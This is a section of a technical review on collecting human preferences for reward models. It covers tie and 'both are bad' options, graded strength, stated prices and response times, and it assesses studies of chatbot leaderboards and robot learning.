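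Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a draw means two chatbots are equally capable. They tested four rating systems on three sets of live votes, in which 30% to 40% of results were draws. Each system predicted the next result from the votes so far. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made the predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, even though the results being predicted still included draws. Removing the same number of votes at random had almost no effect.

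The type of question seems to explain part of this. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. For example, if two chatbots both correctly name the capital of France, their draw doesn't show which is better at writing code.

Tang and colleagues also found that the gap between two chatbots' ratings barely predicted draws, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's result. Different definitions may explain some of the conflict. Tang and colleagues' draw rate of 30% to 40% suggests that they counted "both are bad" as a draw, while Lee's lower rates suggest that he did not. Lee also measured closeness by the direct results between two chatbots rather than by their overall ratings. A weak link between ratings and draws is not very surprising anyway, because ties in the Rao-Kupper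 model become rarer only slowly as the rating gap grows.

The reason for ignoring ties in leaderboards doesn't apply to training. A leaderboard rates a chatbot across all questions, so a draw on an easy question can distort the chatbot's rating. But a reward model rates individual answers, and two correct answers to an easy question should get similar rewards.

### Near-copies tie more often and also win more clearly

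Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that ties are also more common when the options are alike. Votes between two versions of the same chatbot ended in a tie 44% of the time, and votes between different sizes of one chatbot 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated chatbots. These rates probably include "both are bad" votes. The difference mostly remained when the pairs being compared had similarly close scores.

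When people did pick a winner between related models, however, their votes were more one-sided than the models' overall scores predicted. The larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other chatbots implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to near-copies sharing most of their features, so that people compare them on the few details that differ. People call a tie if none of those details matters, and otherwise they can easily spot the better model.

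A model with a single tie threshold for all pairs can't reproduce this pattern. The pattern could matter for robots whenever software makes pairs by slightly varying one good trajectory. Such pairs should produce more ties than pairs of unrelated runs, but also clearer winners when one variation bumps into something. The robot shouldn't infer from the many ties that the person is generally indifferent.

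The study also shows that combining the two kinds of tie can distort an analysis. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of a chatbot were more one-sided than the scores implied. With Davidson's model, the factor was 1.21 when they counted every kind of tie and 1.43 when they counted only plain ties.

### "Both are bad" is a judgement on a moving scale

Voters who choose "both are bad" are comparing the answers with what they consider acceptable, and that standard can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes comparing chatbots whose versions never changed. For the same pair of chatbots, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger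 chatbot's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so people had become harder to satisfy without changing which answers they preferred.

Stricter judges, rather than harder questions, are the most likely explanation for the rise. Chen and colleagues found a similar rise after adjusting for the questions' topic and difficulty, and a somewhat smaller one on easy questions in English. The rise also appeared within individual visitors' votes, at 1.90 points a month, and newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. But the voting records don't contain the questions themselves, and a visitor who has used chatbots for a year may ask trickier questions in ways that difficulty labels miss.

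The star raters in the cup-and-ball study shifted in the same direction within a few minutes, once they had seen the robot succeed. An analyst who counted "both are bad" votes as ties would see "equal" votes rise steadily and might wrongly conclude that the chatbots' answers were becoming more alike.

### When to offer the option and how to record it

A tie button is most useful when many pairs are likely to be close, such as when software generates them from small variations or the robot has nearly finished learning. It spares people from guessing, and ties between visibly different runs can teach the robot how a person balances one feature against another. The button adds little if nearly all pairs have an obvious winner. It can also reduce the information collected if people use it to avoid thinking about a choice they could have made.

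To avoid losing slight preferences, a project can ask people who press "about equal" which run they would pick if they had to. The extra question takes a moment and applies only to ties. Storing both answers records the slight preference without presenting it as a firm one, and repeating some of these pairs would show whether those preferences are consistent.

"Both bad" works better as a separate question than as a fourth button. On Chatbot Arena, people who press it can't also indicate which answer was less bad. A robot at the start of its training produces almost only bad runs, and it has to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still. If annotators could dismiss such pairs with one click, the robot would lose the comparisons it needs most. Asking first which run is better and then whether either is acceptable would keep both judgements. The second answer should be recorded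 with its date, and repeating a few fixed reference pairs throughout the project would show whether people are becoming stricter. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on the Arena votes. They estimated the monthly drift from other chatbots' pairs, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Degree-of-preference inputs raise the same issues. A slider left in the middle can mean any kind of tie in the table at the start of this section, or that the person hasn't moved the handle. A graded scale with no zero, like the one in HelpSteer3, forces annotators who see no difference to call one answer "slightly better", which makes slight preferences look less reliable than they are.

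Whatever the format, the database should store the button a person pressed and not just the number 0.5, because nobody can later tell from the number alone what the person meant. A project can also measure its annotators' threshold, instead of guessing it, by including some pairs that are equal by design, such as the same movement filmed twice. If people call a share t of these pairs equal, then ν is (1 + t)/(1 − t). With 100 such pairs and 20 ties, the estimate of ν would be 1.5, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 1.8.

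## Training tests: does strength of preference improve the learned model?

Asking annotators for strengths of preference, such as "slightly better", is useful only if a model can learn from them. Models usually improve when they learn from strengths that researchers have simulated, but the gains have been smaller and less consistent when people state the strength themselves. Nearly all the training tests that use people's answers involve language models, so they are indirect evidence about robots.

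### Three ways to use "slightly better"

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build an annotator's graded judgement, such as "A is slightly better than B", into a reward model.

One is a margin. The software subtracts a fixed number from the reward difference before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. With a margin of 1 for "slightly better", the loss is

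−log [1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB − 1)))]

When developing its language model Llama 2, Meta tried margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the ratings "negligibly better", "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better".

A soft target expresses the grade as a probability, as in *Weak Human Preference Supervision*. A target of 0.75 for "slightly better" corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1.

The method that Afsharrad and colleagues propose treats the grades as ordered categories. Cut-points divide the range of reward differences into bands, one for each grade. Suppose the band for "slightly better" runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The model assumes that the annotator forms a noisy impression of the difference and reports the band it falls into. With d for the reward difference, the chance of "slightly better" is

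1/(1 + exp(d − 1.5)) − 1/(1 + exp(d − 0.5))

The software learns the cut-points and the rewards together from the data. With only one grade in each direction, the method is equivalent to the Rao-Kupper model of ties, and the cut-point equals ln ν.

The slope of each loss shows how strongly a single "slightly better" judgement pushes the two rewards apart. A negative value means the judgement pulls them together.

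| Current reward difference in A's favour | Plain choice of A | Margin of 1 | Soft target of 0.75 | Cut-points at 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.20 | −0.74 |

A margin gives a "slightly better" judgement more influence than a plain choice, while a soft target gives it less when the two rewards start out equal. The methods differ most when the model already rates A much higher than B. The margin still pushes the rewards slightly further apart, whereas the soft target and the cut-points pull them closer together. A margin therefore treats "slightly better" only as evidence that A is better by at least some amount, while the other two methods also treat it as evidence that A is not much better.

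Margins and soft targets require someone to choose the numbers in advance, although nobody has shown that the steps between grades are equal. Learned cut-points avoid that choice, but once the model has put every training pair in the right band, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the rewards and cut-points by the same factor. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large cut-points.

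### Learned cut-points against fixed numbers

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods by training reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three language models. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The table shows average results over the six combinations of dataset and language model. It also includes a simpler method that multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade.

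| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cut-points, the same in both directions | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Loss multiplied by the grade | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft target | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The cut-points have the best average on both benchmarks, but they beat the best of the three other methods in only 7 of 12 comparisons. The more important comparison for this report is between the four methods and a model trained on plain choices, which the main results don't include.

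A separate analysis tests this for one language model trained on HelpSteer2. The plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors on RewardBench, and the model with learned cut-points made 282. This is a substantial improvement, but it comes from a single combination of dataset and language model. The paper also reports that the average size of an error, measured as the reward difference in favour of the wrong answer, fell by 87%. This figure is harder to interpret because the penalty on large cut-points probably also keeps the rewards small. It would be fairer to measure each model's errors relative to the size of its correct reward differences.

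The model that learned its cut-points during training also predicted grades better than the alternatives. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives about 55% and 85% for validation data.) The researchers fitted cut-points to the other models after training, and the best of these predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time. Guessing uniformly among the seven grades would give 14%. The model therefore learned something about the strength of people's preferences, though it still got most exact grades wrong.

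One robustness test raises some doubt about how much the exact grades matter. Afsharrad and colleagues moved training labels by one grade to imitate annotators who use the scale differently. When they shifted every label, the average RewardBench score was between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They attribute this to the cut-points absorbing the shift. The benchmark may also not be very sensitive to the grades, because it only checks which answer scores higher.

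### What the margin contributes

Khorasani and colleagues trained language models on HelpSteer3 with DPO, and their baselines isolate the effect of the strength margin. They trained one version of each model with ordinary DPO and another with a margin of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the grade. A separate reward model then scored both versions' answers to new prompts.

For a model with about 1 billion parameters, adding the margin made almost no difference. The version trained with it won 50.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 400 prompts and 50.6% on another 800. The table shows the results for a model with 8 billion parameters, along with those for other methods.

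| Method | Uses grades? | Wins against DPO, 400 prompts | Wins against DPO, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin that depends on the grade | Yes | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| The same with margins a quarter smaller | Yes | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Soft targets | Yes | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| Same margin for every pair, rewards averaged over answer length | No | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Margin that depends on the grade, rewards averaged over answer length | Yes | 62.0% | 56.6% |
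| The same with a learned noise level for each prompt | Yes | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The margin alone gave the larger model a modest advantage. On the 800 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 51.4% to 58.2%, but the interval for the average reward difference includes zero. Soft targets did not help. The version the researchers chose in earlier tuning used a target of 90% for "slightly better" and nearly 99% for "better", so it treated most grades almost like plain choices.

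The best method in the table does much better, but most of its advantage comes from the other two changes. SimPO, in the fourth row, ignores the grades and uses one margin for every pair. It did about as well as the grade-dependent margin when both averaged rewards over answer length. SimPO also leaves out the copy of the original model that DPO uses as a reference, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the grades. The order was different on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared the answers with those of another language model. The length-adjusted win rates were 17.8% for the grade-dependent margin with averaged rewards, 16.4% for ordinary DPO and 15.3% for SimPO.

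Even the modest gain in the first row may not come from the grades. Adding any margin changes training, because the software continues to push the rewards apart for pairs it already ranks correctly. A control that assigned the same margins to pairs at random would show how much the grades contribute. Each method also had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The HelpSteer3 grades are also probably more reliable than one person's answers, because they come from votes that NVIDIA filtered for agreement. A robot learning from a single user would get noisier grades.

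### Why choices alone can favour the wrong model

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a more basic reason for collecting strength of preference. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, they prove that no training method can always find the model a developer likes best if it uses only which answer is better for each prompt.

The proof uses two language models and two prompts. Model 1 answers prompt 1 better, model 2 answers prompt 2 better, and they answer everything else identically. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about prompt 1 and therefore prefers model 1, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers model 2. If both developers record which answers they prefer, they produce the same dataset. A training method that uses only this dataset has to give them both the same model, so one of them gets the model they like less. Collecting more choices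 between answers wouldn't help, because the two developers would agree on every choice.

The paper illustrates this with three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. The second has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable.

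The problem arises only when training has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another, since a model that was best on both would satisfy everyone. To see whether this happens in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Some of these increases may reflect overfitting, so the figure only roughly indicates how often training makes such trade-offs.

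How often people choose one response over another doesn't reliably measure how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people would reject an obvious spelling mistake about as consistently as dangerous medical advice.

The proof is less of a problem for robots like the drink-serving arm. Two chatbot answers being compared respond to the same prompt, so choosing between them doesn't show how to trade off one prompt against another. A single pair of robot videos can contain the relevant trade-off. If one run drips water on the counter and the other passes too close to the pan, a plain choice between them shows which flaw matters more. Because the arm's reward uses the same few weights in every scene, the robot can apply that preference in other scenes. The proof matters more for a robot that learns many unrelated tasks, because people rarely compare flaws from different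 tasks, such as a badly folded shirt and a broken plate.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure strength, Whitfill and Slocum asked people for a price. Annotators saw two answers to a prompt, put the better one on top and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. Unlike words such as "slightly", prices have a natural scale, because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least for small sums. The software can therefore use the price directly as a target for the reward difference, by minimizing

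(rA − rB − price)²

Five annotators gave more than 25,000 judgements of this kind. They estimated informally that adding a price made each judgement take about 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. The extra time seems small for people who already have to read two answers.

The examples suggest that the prices make sense. In one with a high price (6.34), the question was about common data structures, and the worse answer was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In one with a low price (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" reasonably well.

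The prices were hypothetical. For part of the dataset, annotators stated how many times more valuable an improvement was than a reference improvement, instead of giving a price. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's prices by their standard deviation, which has the same drawback as rescaling slider answers. On a small set of shared examples, annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

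Two of the paper's experiments directly test strengths of preference that people stated as prices. In the first, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they chose an answer and stated a price, and afterwards they said which model they preferred overall. The software then used either the choices or the prices to decide which model should get more weight.

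| Information used | Picked the preferred model, all 401 cases | Picked the preferred model, the 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Prices | 90.3% | 91.7% |

The two methods usually agreed, but when they didn't, the prices were right much more often. Based on the percentages, the annotator had no overall preference in 12 of the 48 disagreements, and both methods counted as correct. In the other 36, the prices favored the right model 32 times and the choices 4 times.

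This is the clearest evidence that stated strengths can resolve the trade-offs in the proof. It shows that people's prices fit their own overall judgements, but the software adjusted only a single number, so it doesn't show that a neural network learns better from prices. Annotators judged the models as a whole just after giving three prices, so they may have added those prices up. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising results, so the gain may be somewhat smaller in a new study.

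The other experiment trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that uses the prices.

| Test | Choices only | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred answer higher on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with expensive improvements counting for more | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
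| The same, only for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, which fits the theory that prices should mainly help the model get the important pairs right. The model trained on prices was better on expensive improvements and on differences in substance, but worse on differences in style. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had sorted the differences into substance and style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model trained on prices won about 55% more often, although both models lost the vast majority of comparisons. General tests of knowledge and reasoning showed almost no difference.

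These results are encouraging but fragile. An accuracy of 51% is hardly better than guessing, so neither model had learned much about which answers people prefer. The figures depend heavily on β, a setting that controls how far DPO moves a model from its starting point. At a lower β, accuracy was 50% with choices and 65% with prices, while at a higher β it was 34% with both, well below chance. Prices did better than choices on important pairs at every setting, but results that vary this much need repeated runs and error bars, and the paper gives neither for this experiment.

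Whitfill and Slocum also found that models trained on prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices, which shows that the prices aren't pure noise. But as in the slider study, the test used the same format as the better model's training data.

### What exact strengths can achieve

In a separate experiment, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the human annotators with an existing reward model, which scored pairs of answers from a large dataset. Ordinary DPO used only the ranking of the two answers, while the price-based method used the exact difference between their scores. Whitfill and Slocum then rated the trained models' new answers with the same kind of score.

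The model trained on exact differences improved its average score by 50% more than the one trained on choices. After 2,000 training steps, it scored higher than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that strengths would be worth collecting even if doing so left only a tenth as much data, though the step counts more directly support a seventh. The inference holds only for strengths without noise. A person stating a price is far less precise than a program subtracting one score from another, so the experiment shows how much a training method can gain from perfect strengths, but not how much a project would gain by asking people.

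Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, studied how fine the grades need to be. They used soft targets and suggested telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer A. Annotators would then be predicting other people's preferences instead of reporting how much they care themselves. A preference about a drop of water would get a very high grade if nearly everyone shared it.

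The theoretical argument for finer scales assumes that people's answers are correct on average. Suppose 80% of the population prefers A. In a forced choice, 80% of answers would be 1 and the rest 0. In a three-way choice, 60% could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. On a scale with steps of 0.25, 80% could be 0.75 and 20% could be 1. The average is 0.8 each time, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06 to 0.01. With unlimited data, all three formats would lead to the same reward model, but with limited data, finer scales help because each answer contains less random variation.

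To test this, Liu and colleagues used a reward model with 27 billion parameters as an oracle, meaning that they treated its probabilities as correct. For each pair of answers, they drew labels with two, three or five levels at random from the oracle's probability. They then trained two small language models as reward models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Accuracy, Llama with 1 billion parameters | Accuracy, Gemma with 2 billion parameters |
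|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Finer labels improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from adding a middle option. Going from two levels to three raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, while going from three to five added 0.8 points for one and almost nothing for the other. Each figure is an average of five runs, which varied little. If people behaved like the oracle, a three-way choice would capture most of the benefit of a five-level scale.

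People probably don't behave like the oracle, whose labels are sampled so that they are correct on average at every level of detail, as the theory assumes. Human annotators may overuse the middle of the scale, avoid its ends or become noisier when they have more options. The accuracy figures also measure only whether the reward model ranks answers correctly, not how well it learns the size of the differences between them.

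### Why a quick choice can mean a strong preference

Researchers can also estimate strength of preference without asking for it. If people choose faster when one option is clearly better, their response time contains information about strength that the choice alone doesn't. Recording response time requires no extra effort from the annotator.

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain the link between response time and strength of preference with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. In this model, a person gradually gathers evidence for options A and B. The evidence moves up and down at random but drifts towards the better option, faster when the difference in reward is larger. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches an upper barrier and B when it reaches a lower one. A cautious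 person has barriers that are further apart, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes.

With a for the distance from the starting point to either barrier and d for the reward difference, the model gives two formulas:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−2ad))

average decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad)

The first is the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale. When d is 0, the average time is a². The table shows both quantities for a = 1, with time in arbitrary units.

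| Reward difference | Chance of picking A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A difference of 4 is hard to distinguish from a difference of 2 by counting choices, but people take about half as long to decide when the difference is 4. Response times therefore help most with pairs where one option is strongly preferred and forced choices provide the least information.

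Li and colleagues used this in a bandit problem, in which software has to find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. Their method divides the average choice (1 for A, −1 for B) by the average decision time to estimate d/a. To test it, they fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets and simulated new choices and times. Using the times as well as the choices consistently reduced the number of wrong final recommendations. In further simulations, the times added little for weak preferences but did no harm.

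The datasets came from people, but the test used answers simulated from the model that the method assumes. Real response times also include time spent reading or watching the options, and online workers may be distracted. Li and colleagues found that not knowing the reading time made little difference in their simulations, where they assumed it was the same for every question.

That assumption is unrealistic for long texts, and a large reward model poses a further problem. Most pairs in its training data appear only once, so the software can't average the times for each pair and has to predict them. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that tolerates mistakes in this prediction:

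(choice − (observed time − predicted time) × first reward estimate − reward difference × predicted time)²

The first reward estimate can come from a model trained only on choices. The software then learns a better estimate of the reward difference by minimizing the average loss.

For example, suppose the predicted time is 10% too high. Without the middle term, the loss would make the reward difference about 9% too small. With this correction, the error also depends on the first reward estimate. If that estimate is 20% too high, the final reward difference is only about 2% too high, and if the estimate is right, the error disappears.

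Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially as the rewards get larger, but grows much more slowly when response times are also used. Their response-time loss also consistently beat choice-only training in tests with synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. As with the bandit study, the evidence depends on how well the drift-diffusion model describes the people answering.

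### Inferred strength with real annotators

*ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, makes a weaker assumption about time, which is that the same annotator tends to be faster when a preference is stronger. The method groups each annotator's comparisons, sorts them by speed, and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward differences. It also ends each list with an imaginary comparison whose reward difference is zero, which teaches the model to give the preferred answer the higher reward. If a list contains only one real comparison, the method is identical to Bradley-Terry.

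Suppose an annotator answered one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, and the model predicts a reward difference of 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The method gives a probability of 49% to the ranking that puts the faster answer first. If the predictions were reversed, that probability would be 22%, so training would push the model to swap the predictions.

With simulated response times, *ResponseRank* needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to reach the same performance. It worked even when the simulated annotators differed in speed, because it never compared one annotator's times with another's. Its learned reward differences also matched the true ones more closely in size than Bradley-Terry's did. Researchers can't make this comparison for human preferences, because the true rewards are unknown.

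Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on real judgements from 227 crowdworkers in the MultiPref dataset and compared several signals of preference strength it contains. They repeated the training 30 times and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

| Signal of strength | Source | Result compared with Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Recorded during annotation | Performed poorly |
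| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | Each annotator's own answer | +0.6 points (p = .41) |
| Agreement | How many of the four annotators agreed | +3.0 points |

Response times, which had worked well in simulation, were not a useful signal. One likely reason is that annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and justify their answers. The recorded time therefore included much more than the choice itself. A dataset in which people only click on the better answer would be a fairer test.

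Stated strength did better than response time, but its gain over Bradley-Terry was small enough to be due to chance. The test was also not very sensitive to stated strength, because there were only two grades and the method can learn from them only when the same annotator's list contains both. Cut-points or prices might have drawn more information from the same people, but the result gives little reason to expect a large gain from a "slight or clear" button.

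Agreement between annotators was the most useful signal. With it, the reward model matched the final Bradley-Terry result using about 30% fewer pairs. However, each pair needs several annotators, so this doesn't mean 30% less work than asking one person about each pair. Agreement also measures how widely people share a preference, not how strongly any of them holds it. Researchers can calculate it from forced choices, without asking anyone for a degree of preference. A useful further test would compare *ResponseRank* with a Bradley-Terry model trained on all four votes separately, since a three-to-one split already pulls that model's predicted probability towards 75%.

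The study also included a control that gave comparisons random strength rankings. Although these rankings contained no information about people's preferences, the control beat the main Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's own test set, probably because it reduced overfitting, but not on RewardBench 2. The MultiPref result is a good reason to include random strengths as a control whenever a method appears to benefit from real ones, as the margin did on HelpSteer3.

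For robots, Kaufmann and colleagues tested strength of preference only in simulation. They trained reward models for three walking and swimming robots and a driving task, using the difference in programmed reward as the strength of each preference. The reward models were generally more accurate, and robots trained with them tended to perform better. But with only five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error, even though the strengths contained no human mistakes.

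Response times may be even harder to use with robot videos than with text. People can't judge a run until they have seen the important part. If that part is a collision in the last second, they may answer late even when the choice is easy. Timing answers from the end of both videos would remove some of this delay, but many people will have decided by then. Researchers could instead start timing at the first visible difference between the runs, although they would have to find that moment in every pair.
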